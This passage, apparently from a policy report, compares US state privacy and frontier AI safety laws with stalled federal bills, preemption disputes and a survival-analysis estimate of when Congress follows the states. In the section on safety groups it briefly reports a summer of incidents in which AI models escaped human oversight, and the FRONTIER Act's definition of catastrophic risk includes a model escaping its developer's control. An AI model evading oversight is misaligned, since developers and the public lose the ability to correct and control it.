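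Business groups spent much of 2019 trying to narrow the act. Mactaggart went back to the voters in 2020 with Proposition 24, which passed with about 56% of the vote. It added new duties for companies and created the California Privacy Protection Agency, now called CalPrivacy. The measure lets the legislature amend the law by a simple majority, but only in ways that further its purpose of protecting privacy, so companies that want a weaker law now need another ballot measure or an act of Congress.

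In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, Butler (2025), who directs a privacy advocacy group, dates the big technology companies' complaints about a "patchwork" of state laws to that vote. This is a little late, since business groups had begun asking for a preemptive federal law within months of the 2018 act.

### Virginia's lighter version

Virginia passed its Consumer Data Protection Act in early 2021. The act took its structure from a Washington State bill that had repeatedly failed, partly because legislators there could not agree whether individuals should have the right to sue. Virginia's legislators did not include that right.

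| | California | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Right to sue | Only after certain data breaches, for $100 to $750 per person under the original act | None |
| Enforcing body | CalPrivacy and the attorney general | The attorney general |
| Time to fix a violation before a penalty | None guaranteed since 2023 | 30 days |
| Opting out of data sales | Companies must honour a signal that a browser sends to every site | People must ask each company |
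| Sensitive data, such as health or precise location | Companies may use it until the person limits its use | Companies need consent first |
| Limits on handling data | Cover collection, use, sharing and how long a company keeps it | Collection must fit the purposes the company has disclosed |
| Employees' data | Covered | Not covered |

California's law is stricter on most of these points, but not on sensitive data. Both states require companies to assess risky uses of data, and California also requires some companies to audit their cybersecurity regularly.

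Someone whose data 300 companies sell would have to make 300 requests in Virginia, but in California could change one setting to turn on the browser signal. According to CalPrivacy's *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026), a letter to Congress, twelve states now require companies to honour these signals.

Most states that followed started from Virginia's version. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's privacy blog, counts twenty-four states with comprehensive laws:

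| Year | States that passed a law | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 1 |
| 2021 | 2 | 3 |
| 2022 | 2 | 5 |
| 2023 | 8 | 13 |
| 2024 | 7 | 20 |
| 2025 | 0 | 20 |
| 2026, to July | 4 | 24 |

Codamail's *US State Privacy Laws* (2026) explains that some counts are one lower because they leave out Florida, whose law applies mainly to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. The four states that passed privacy laws in 2026 were Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont, and none of those laws takes effect before 2027.

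### How much did lobbying shape the later laws?

Reuters reported in November 2021 that Amazon had drafted the bill that became Virginia's consumer privacy law, after increasing its political donations in the state tenfold over four years.

The evidence for the later laws is mostly indirect. Nineteen states, including ones as politically different as Texas and Minnesota, passed comprehensive privacy laws between 2021 and 2024, and none gave individuals a general right to sue under them. Vermont's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that included a right to sue, but Governor Phil Scott vetoed it, warning that this right would make the state an outlier and hostile to business. In June 2026 Scott signed a law that, like the other three passed that year, largely follows what Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026) calls the familiar consensus framework.

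The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes private lawsuits over privacy violations, interprets the similarity among state privacy laws as a bipartisan consensus on what such a law should contain (*State Privacy Laws Show the SECURE Data Act's Merits and Political Appeal*, 2026). Alabama's bill did pass both chambers without opposition, 104 to 0 and 34 to 0 (DLA Piper, 2026). But a bill can pass unanimously because the companies it would regulate have already gotten the provisions they most oppose removed.

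Several states added duties that Virginia had left out, so lobbying cannot fully explain these laws. Maryland, for example, bans the sale of sensitive data. It seems that industry supplied much of the first draft and kept private lawsuits out, while states could still tighten the other rules.

### The 2022 bill

For years, Republicans had generally wanted a federal privacy law to displace state laws and opposed letting individuals sue, while Democrats had generally wanted private lawsuits and opposed displacing stronger state laws. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 was a trade between the parties. Its main drafters were Frank Pallone, the Democrat who then chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and two senior Republicans, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Senator Roger Wicker.

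Democrats agreed to let the bill override most state privacy laws, including most of California's. The bill would have preserved state breach notification laws, an Illinois law on fingerprints and face scans, and Californians' right to sue after a breach. In return, Republicans accepted private lawsuits, but only starting two years after the act took effect, and only if people first notified their state's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission.

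On July 20, 2022, the committee approved the bill 53 to 2. The two votes against came from California Democrats Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán. California's governor, attorney general and privacy agency also opposed it. On September 1, Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House and also a Californian, said the bill did not guarantee the same protections as the state's existing laws, and she never brought it to the floor.

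To win California's support, the bill would have let the state's agency enforce the new federal rules. This was a much weaker concession than the 1967 exception that let California set stricter rules for car exhaust, because the state could not have written stricter privacy rules in future. Proposition 24 had also made California's privacy law hard to weaken, so the state's leaders stood to lose protections that were likely to last.

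Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, also refused to support the bill. According to The Verge Today's *Lawmakers unveil bipartisan comprehensive digital american privacy rights act bill*, she objected to the hurdles that people would face before suing, and her refusal stalled the bill. Pelosi had little reason to force her party through a difficult vote on a bill that the Senate was unlikely to take up, so California's objections mattered less on their own than her decision suggests.

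### The 2024 bill

In April 2024 Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers released a new draft, the American Privacy Rights Act. Both represented Washington State, which had a strict health data law but no comprehensive privacy law to defend. The draft again displaced most state laws. But it made suing easier by dropping the requirement to notify officials first and cutting the waiting period from two years to six months, according to IAPP's *New draft bipartisan US federal privacy bill unveiled*.

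These changes satisfied Cantwell but made the bill harder for Republicans to accept. Before the House committee's scheduled vote, the bill's sponsors removed sections on civil rights and automated decisions, and lost the support of civil rights groups and some Democrats. House Republican leaders, including Majority Leader Steve Scalise, still objected, especially to private lawsuits. The committee cancelled its June 27 meeting just minutes before the scheduled start, and the bill never got a vote.

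California's attorney general and privacy agency opposed this bill too, but there is little evidence that their opposition stopped it. By then the Speaker was a Republican from Louisiana. Congress was divided over the same two questions in 2022 and 2024, but different people stopped each bill.

### Bills since 2025

House Republicans then wrote a privacy bill without bargaining with Democrats. In February 2025 Brett Guthrie, the new chair of the House committee, set up an all-Republican group to draft it. John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced the bill in April 2026 as the *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026), or SECURE Data Act.

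The proposed SECURE Data Act would bar states from enforcing any law that "relates to" its provisions, and individuals could not sue under it. *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape*, an analysis by the research group Future of Privacy Forum, finds the bill closest to the narrower state laws, such as those in Kentucky, Tennessee and Utah, and consistently weaker than California's. It would not require companies to honour browser opt-out signals or assess risky uses of data. Companies would always get 45 days to fix a violation, and they could charge for or ignore a person's requests after the first two in a year.

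CalPrivacy estimates that under the bill, more than 100 million Americans would lose the right to have companies honour their browser signals. Californians would also lose a tool that sends one deletion request to every registered data broker. More than 280,000 people used it within a few months of its launch in January 2026. CalPrivacy has its own interest in the outcome, because the bill would take away much of its power.

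The bill would help people in the twenty-six states that have no comprehensive law. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chairs the relevant subcommittee, stressed this at a hearing on June 3, while Pallone called the preemption clause "sweeping", according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). In a letter the day before, *H.R. 8413, The SECURE Data Act* (2026), eighteen attorneys general and state agencies, led by California's attorney general, had asked Congress for "a floor, not a ceiling" and urged it to reject the bill.

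LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. In October, *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, described it as one of three competing versions of a comprehensive law and said the disputes over preemption and lawsuits were unresolved.

Congress has moved further on children's privacy and safety. The Senate passed an update to the children's privacy law in March 2026. That month the House committee approved the KIDS Act, which would require online platforms to adopt policies against certain harms to children. The vote was along party lines, and Democrats objected that the bill would displace too many state laws. In June Guthrie and Pallone agreed to let states set stricter rules, and they added privacy protections for minors and a federal register of data brokers (Roll Call, *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet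 safety bill*, 2026; *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). The House passed the amended bill on June 29 under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The vote was 267 to 117, eleven more votes than the bill needed.

Senators from both parties opposed the House version because it left out a "duty of care", a broader obligation on platforms to prevent harm to children. The House version had not become law by September. On September 1, a House subcommittee also advanced a Republican bill on children and social media after replacing a proposed ban with a parental consent requirement, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026).

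### What strong state laws do to the federal bargain

Once a large state has a strong law, its members of Congress have a reason to oppose a federal ceiling, because their own voters would lose protection. Companies have a reason to oppose a federal floor, because it would leave California's law in force. A compromise might preserve some state rules, but each exception makes the federal law less valuable to companies. *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues that the exceptions in the 2022 and 2024 bills undermined the point of preemption.

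The 2022 bill fits this account fairly well, but it also suggests that a state needs more than a large delegation. California has 52 of the 435 House seats, about 12%, so it cannot block a bill alone. It had influence in 2022 because a Californian controlled the House's agenda. Five other California Democrats sat on the committee that approved the bill, and none of them voted against it.

A state's delegation also splits by party. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, cosponsors the SECURE Data Act, although it would displace much of his state's privacy law. The twelve states that require companies to honour browser signals have 24 senators, well short of the 41 needed to block a bill. Some of those senators are Republicans from Texas, Montana and Nebraska who may prefer a uniform national rule. Resistance from states with strong laws therefore comes mainly from Democrats, who often oppose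 preemption even when their own state has little to lose.

### Did Congress simply pass few technology laws?

A simpler explanation is that Congress rarely passes technology laws, whatever the states do. Captain Compliance reports that the September 2026 tracker from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, listed 49 privacy proposals from the current Congress, only two of which had become law. In 2012, before any state had a comprehensive privacy law to defend, the Obama administration proposed a consumer privacy bill of rights, and Congress did not pass it. Defensive preemption theory can also explain that failure, because companies then had no such state laws to escape.

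Congress did pass some technology laws in these years. In April 2024 it attached two to a foreign aid package. One required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, and the other barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to certain foreign adversaries. In 2025 it restricted the sale of information about mortgage applicants.

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, is a better test because many states had acted first. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic images made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. New Jersey passed the first state law on the subject in 2004, and 49 states had one by early 2025. In 2022, Congress had given victims a right to sue in federal court. The Senate passed the 2025 act unanimously, and the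 House passed it 409 to 2.

Congress can still pass a technology law after nearly every state has acted, as it did with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images posted without consent. The act did not displace state laws, so members of Congress could support it without giving up their own states' protections. It also required platforms to remove these images when victims asked, whereas most state laws mainly punished the person who posted them and did little to make platforms take them down. Large platforms, including Meta, supported the act, which did not create a new right for individuals to sue them.

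That makes the act consistent with the idea that preemption and private lawsuits are the obstacles to a general privacy law. But the act was also narrow, and almost nobody defends the conduct it punishes, whereas a general privacy law would affect much of the economy. The other federal laws that passed were narrow too, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of preemption from the effect of a bill's breadth.

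The KIDS Act comes closer to doing so. It went from a party-line committee vote to a two-thirds majority in the House within four months, after its sponsors replaced a ceiling, which blocks stricter state laws, with a floor, which allows them. The sponsors also made other concessions to Democrats, so the change in preemption may not fully explain the added support. The senators who then objected mostly complained that the federal standard was too weak, and a floor does not fix that for children in states without a stricter law.

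## Frontier AI safety laws, 2024 to 2026

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models since 2025, and Congress has passed none. The state laws require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. In 2025 Republican leaders in Washington tried to block state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. By the summer of 2026 members of both parties were proposing federal safety rules, but they disagreed about whether states could still set stricter ones.

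Private lawsuits are the other main obstacle to a federal privacy law. They matter less for frontier AI, because neither California nor New York lets individuals sue under its frontier law, and the main House bill would not let them sue developers either.

### California's veto and second attempt

California's legislature passed the first frontier safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required yearly independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A first violation could have brought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and later violations up to 30%.

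Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), published by the technology industry association CCIA, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and that its requirements were not matched to the risk.

In 2025, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, introduced a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on September 29, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and puts most of its duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new model. SB 53 protects employees who raise safety concerns,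 and caps fines at $1 million per violation.

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. The approach holds companies to promises they have already made. But each company writes its own promises, so a developer with a lax framework can easily obey the law.

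### How New York and Illinois followed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California's SB 53 became law. That version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). But New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill before signing it, as KPMG explains, and Kathy Hochul used this power to rewrite much of the act. She signed it on December 19, 2025.

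*Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) found that Hochul's amendments brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law. The two laws now have "largely identical scope and core requirements", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. New York exempts universities doing research, and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York gives them 72 hours. New York also gave its financial regulator the power to oversee developers and write rules. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

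Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. KPMG (2026) describes the law as based on the other two, with some additional requirements. The most important is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers starting in 2028, which no other state requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Parts of SB 1047 have therefore reappeared in other states' laws. New York adopted the bill's 72-hour deadline and Illinois adopted its yearly audits, but neither adopted fines that rise with the cost of the model. Each state copied most of the existing law and then added something stricter.

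More states may join them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the foreign policy think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and cites similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced the Michigan bill.

Colorado's 2024 AI act aims to prevent discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, so it applies to many ordinary companies that use AI. The legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 2026 while it considered how to narrow the law. Much of the argument about burdensome state AI laws concerns acts like Colorado's, not the frontier laws.

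### Attempts to block state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill (eWeek, *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*). The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the campaign for the moratorium, voted to remove it after an attempted compromise collapsed. An attempt that November to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed.

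President Trump then issued an executive order on December 11, 2025, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money and told White House advisers to draft a federal law that would displace state rules.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force would have to persuade a court that the law was unconstitutional or overridden by existing federal law. After the pork case, showing that a state law affects business in other states would not be enough. According to KPMG, it was unclear as of August 2026 whether the administration would challenge any of the three frontier laws.

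The administration also began to take some interest in frontier safety. In early June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of developers' new frontier models before release.

### The June draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Two more members of each party joined them. The draft covered frontier safety, worker training, cybersecurity and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

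The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said this would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The office also said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws, though the draft did not distinguish this from preemption.

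States could still have regulated how people and companies use AI. DLA Piper's *US Federal* gives companion chatbot laws as an example of what would have survived.

AI safety groups objected at once. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum and would stop states from addressing new harms. His group had already begun an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state. Some conservatives also disliked preemption. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

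### What the FRONTIER Act would require

On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and their four cosponsors introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve certain conduct, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

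The bill divides developers into three tiers. Each must meet the requirements of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a framework, register with the government and pay for a yearly outside audit |
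| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to assess whether its safeguards are good enough |

These tests would cover somewhat different companies than the state laws do. A new company that had spent $2 billion on AI but earned $60 million in three years would count as large under the bill, but not in California. A company that earned $600 million a year and had spent $500 million on AI in three years would count as large in California, but not under the bill.

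An auditor checks whether a company did what it promised in its framework, while a verifier judges whether the framework and the company's other safeguards are adequate. Verifiers report at least every six months. A new official in the Commerce Department would license them and set minimum requirements for frameworks. This would address the main weakness of the state laws, which is that a company can comply by following a weak framework it wrote itself.

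But the bill's test of adequacy is loose. A developer must reduce the risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it, taking into account the likelihood and size of both. Suppose a developer expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits but sees a 1% chance that it will cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. A verifier might weigh a disaster more heavily, but the bill does not specify how much more.

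The bill itself also does not require a company to make the changes that a verifier recommends. The company must explain within two weeks what it has done or plans to do, and the verifier then says whether that is enough. Commerce Department rules could make some corrections compulsory.

The government's strongest power would be an emergency order, which would let the Commerce Secretary restrict or suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days, and the Secretary could issue it without warning if there was no time to give one. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million for each day of each violation, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

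In return, no other part of the federal government, including the president, could restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same, for models with a link to New York | Large frontier developers | Three tiers, based on computation, revenue and AI spending |
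| Documents | Framework and a report on each new model | Much the same, plus registration | Safety protocols, including risk assessments | Framework, model reports and registration |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Required | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside audits | None required | None required | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers |
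| Effect on other states' laws | None | None | None | July version displaces them on three subjects. November version reportedly keeps stricter ones |

The bill would also allow much larger fines than California or New York does. California's limit is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The FRONTIER Act's usual limit is also $1 million, but it counts each day as a separate violation, so a company that published its framework thirty days late could owe $30 million.

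### What would happen to the state laws

The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing how they manage catastrophic risks, undergoing outside audits, and reporting incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and apply general laws that do not single out AI developers.

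The July ban on state laws is narrower than the one in the June draft, which covered any state law on model development. According to Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent audits of AI, praised the narrower preemption and the stronger auditing rules, and called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far. But the July ban has no end date, while the June one would have ended after three years.

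The meaning of "new" could be disputed in court. The word might cover any duty that goes beyond the federal act, or only duties a state adopts after the act passes. SB 53 would survive under the second reading. The sponsors' summary shows they meant to displace SB 53, but judges start from the words of the statute and might apply the presumption against preemption.

Some kinds of state law fall outside all three areas. The bill does not mention whistleblower protections, so those in SB 53 would probably survive. A state might even be able to ban the release of dangerous models, as New York's legislature first proposed, because a ban is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. A developer would argue that such a ban obstructed the federal scheme, the kind of argument that succeeded for the carmaker in *Geier*. Still, it would be odd for Congress to displace California's modest reporting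 duties but leave room for a much harsher law.

The bill's timing could leave a gap in regulation. The preemption clause would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up its system for receiving incident reports. If the bill passed as written, a company could be free of California's framework rule for months before the federal one applied.

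The gap for verification could be longer, because the largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the department licensed one able to take on the work. The department might also miss its deadlines, as the federal cybersecurity agency did with its incident rule. One remedy would be to keep each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins.

States would keep some influence. A state attorney general could choose to receive incident reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules, although a federal lawsuit would take priority. Congress made a similar compromise over nutrition labels in 1990.

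### The November proposals

The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the science committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after that. In mid-September, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led members of both parties in asking House leaders to act on AI immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026)). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor.

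On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The new version would reportedly let states keep stricter laws. If so, Trahan has dropped the part of the bill that safety groups most disliked, but also one of the main reasons Rep. Jay Obernolte gave for the bill. In July his office presented it as a uniform national standard that would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations".

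The same day, Beyer, Sara Jacobs of California and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with fines for violations and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

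Republicans are less united on preempting state AI laws than they were on preempting state privacy laws, and some Democrats have been willing to override state AI laws. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, cosponsored the July bill even though it would displace his own state's law.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any of these bills it has not passed will lapse. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

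### Who wants preemption, and why

The White House wants Congress to override state AI laws, mainly because it believes they slow innovation. It has been less clear about what should replace them. In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). His response to a bill with audits and emergency orders would help show which statement he meant.

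Many AI companies want one national rule instead of a different one in each state, but the leading developers have not always agreed on tactics. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that the federal government should handle frontier safety, and in 2025 it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. Anthropic also said it preferred a federal standard, but it opposed the ten-year moratorium and endorsed SB 53 because it did not expect Congress to act soon enough.

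Safety groups want federal rules but do not trust Congress to make them strong. On September 16, after a summer of incidents in which AI models had escaped human oversight, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders. They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor. Of these, the July bill would provide the audits and part of the standards. The government would set minimum requirements for frameworks, but each company would write its own.

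State officials have similar reasons to oppose a ceiling, which would also take away some of their authority. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the moratorium in May 2025. However, California's SB 53 lets the state accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal standard is at least as strict.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has proposed a compromise in which Congress would stop states from passing certain kinds of AI law for three years and require the largest developers to publish their safety plans. The time limit would force Congress to look at the question again, though it might keep renewing the ban, as it did with internet taxes.

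SB 53 looks more like a future national standard than a flawed law under Fu and Phillips-Robins's test for overriding an outlier state. KPMG thinks laws like it could become a national standard in practice, and the federal bills borrow most of its main ideas, which is evidence against the view that it is badly designed.

### Do the state laws already conflict?

At the end of 2026, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois mostly did not conflict, although supporters of preemption often say that developers face conflicting state rules. A developer can fulfill the main duties of all three laws, and can write one framework that satisfies them. If it reports every incident within 72 hours, or 24 hours when lives are in danger, it meets both California's and New York's deadlines. It can probably use the Illinois audit to check its compliance elsewhere.

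The earlier formula for overlapping rules gives a rough estimate of the cost of compliance. Suppose a tenth of New York's law is new to a company that already follows California's, and three-tenths of the Illinois law is new because of the audits. Complying with all three laws would then cost 1.4 times as much as complying with California's alone. These shares are guesses, but even if they were twice as large, complying with all three would cost less than complying with two laws that didn't overlap.

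Companies still have to duplicate some work. They must decide whether an event is reportable under each state's definition and send confidential details to several offices, any of which might leak them. New York's financial regulator can also write new rules, so the states' requirements may diverge even if no legislature amends its law.

These costs seem too small to explain why companies would accept the FRONTIER Act. The Act requires nearly everything the three state laws do and adds licensed verifiers, daily fines and emergency orders, so it would probably cost the largest developers more than the state laws combined. A company that cared only about current costs would prefer no federal law.

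Companies may be thinking about what states will do next. Each state so far has added something to the previous state's law, and a later one could revive the fines in SB 1047 or New York's original ban on releasing risky models. A developer could not easily limit the effect of such a ban to one state, because it trains a model once and offers it everywhere online. If a state as large as New York passed one, the developer might have to withhold the model nationwide. This risk is a much better argument for preemption than the current differences in reporting deadlines, but the July bill addresses it poorly. The bill clearly displaces the duties the states already agree on, but it might not stop a state from banning a model.

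## How long federal law took to arrive

States or cities were the first to regulate eight of the risks described so far. Congress passed general statutes on four of them, two to seventeen years after the first state or local law. The other four still have no general federal statute, although one was first regulated in the 1970s. If frontier AI follows the same pattern, the chance of a federal law within five years of California's SB 53 is about one in four, but dating just two of the cases differently would halve that estimate.

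### From the first state law to the first federal one

The gaps below are differences between calendar years. Internet taxes are missing because they concern revenue, not risk.

| Subject | First binding state or local law | First general federal statute | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified food | Vermont, 2014 | 2016 | 2 |
| Car emissions | California, 1961 | 1965 | 4 |
| Commercial email | Nevada, 1997 | 2003 | 6 |
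| Plant closings | Maine, 1971 | 1988 | 17 |
| Consumer privacy | California, 2018 | None | 8, open |
| Data breaches | California, 2002 | None | 24, open |
| Greenhouse gases | California, 2002 | None | 24, open |
| Recombinant DNA | Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1977 | None | 49, open |
| Frontier AI | California, 2025 | None | 1, open |

Several of these dates are debatable. California began work on vehicle emissions in 1957, but its first requirement for carmakers came in 1961. Connecticut passed a food-labelling law a year before Vermont did, but Connecticut's law depended on other states joining. EPA limited greenhouse gas emissions from cars in 2010, but the greenhouse gas case counts as open because EPA acted under a much older statute.

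### Why the average misleads

In the four cases where Congress has acted, federal law followed state law by just over seven years on average. That average is a poor guide to AI because it leaves out the four subjects on which Congress has still not acted. If Congress passed laws on all four tomorrow, the average for the eight would be nearly seventeen years.

Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They often use the Kaplan-Meier method, which counts each patient for as long as the researchers followed that patient. Applied to laws, it estimates the share of subjects still without a federal statute after *t* years:

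*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*/*n*)

The product has one factor for each year, up to *t*, in which Congress passed a law. For each of those years, *d* is the number of federal laws passed and *n* is the number of cases that still had no federal law just before that year.

Eight cases were waiting when the food-labelling law arrived in year two, so the first factor is 7/8. Seven were waiting when Congress acted on cars in year four, and six when it acted on email in year six. Consumer privacy then drops out, because it has waited only eight years and nobody knows how much longer it will take. That leaves four cases in year seventeen, when Congress acted on plant closings:

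*S*(17) = 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6 × 3/4 = 0.47

So an estimated 53% of subjects have a federal law after seventeen years, and the figure is the same after twenty.

The first row below gives this estimate, and the other rows change the cases or their dates. The second row uses a start date of 1957 for cars and 1982 for plant closings, the year Philadelphia passed the first notice rule with a serious penalty. The third row adds intimate images published without consent, which New Jersey first regulated in 2004 and Congress regulated in 2025.

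| Version | Law within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 25% | 38% | 53% |
| Different starting dates for two cases | 13% | 50% | 50% |
| Intimate images as a ninth case | 22% | 33% | 47% |
| Only the four cases that began after 2000 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The new starting dates halve the five-year figure and raise the ten-year figure by a third, although the history is the same. The last row may mean that Congress has become slower, but it is based on a single law about food labels.

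Counting from September 2025, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the main estimate is a 25% chance of a federal frontier AI law by September 2030, 38% by 2035 and 53% by 2045. The year or so that has passed since then does not change these figures, because none of the eight subjects got a federal law in its first year.

These numbers are less precise than they look. All eight cases have run for at least six years, and three had a federal law by then. Even if the eight were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for that share would be about 9% to 76%, and they aren't random because they are disputes that scholars found worth writing about. The method also assumes that open cases have the same prospects as the others, which is doubtful for recombinant DNA because Congress had largely lost interest in it by 1980.

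The eight cases show that a federal law can come quickly and that a wait of several decades is not unusual. Because they are few and hand-picked, they can't give the probability of a federal AI law in any particular year, or separate the effects of industry pressure, party politics and the technology itself.

### Does Congress follow the states at all?

The cases all start with a state law, so they can't show whether state activity makes Congress act sooner. *Policy Attention in State and Nation* (Lowery, Gray and Baumgartner, 2008) looked for this effect in twelve broad policy areas, including health, banking and energy. It counted the bills introduced in all fifty state legislatures from 1995 to 1999 and the hearings Congress held on the same subjects. A rise in state bills on a subject should lead to more hearings the next year if states prompt Congress, and fewer if Congress leaves a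 subject alone when states are dealing with it.

They found neither pattern. The estimated effect of the previous year's state bills was never statistically significant, and it switched from positive to negative when they changed the model. Giving more weight to bills from states with larger economies didn't reveal either pattern. In earlier work with similar data, they had found that hearings in Congress did affect what state legislators introduced.

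This is weak evidence that states have no influence. The study had only 36 to 48 observations, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also measured effects no more than a year ahead, and a category as broad as health could hide a strong response to one kind of state law. Lowery and colleagues also cite research by Stacey Hecht, who found that the federal government later took up nearly 60% of the welfare experiments states ran between 1978 and 1996. States may supply the content of federal laws without much affecting when Congress takes up the subject.

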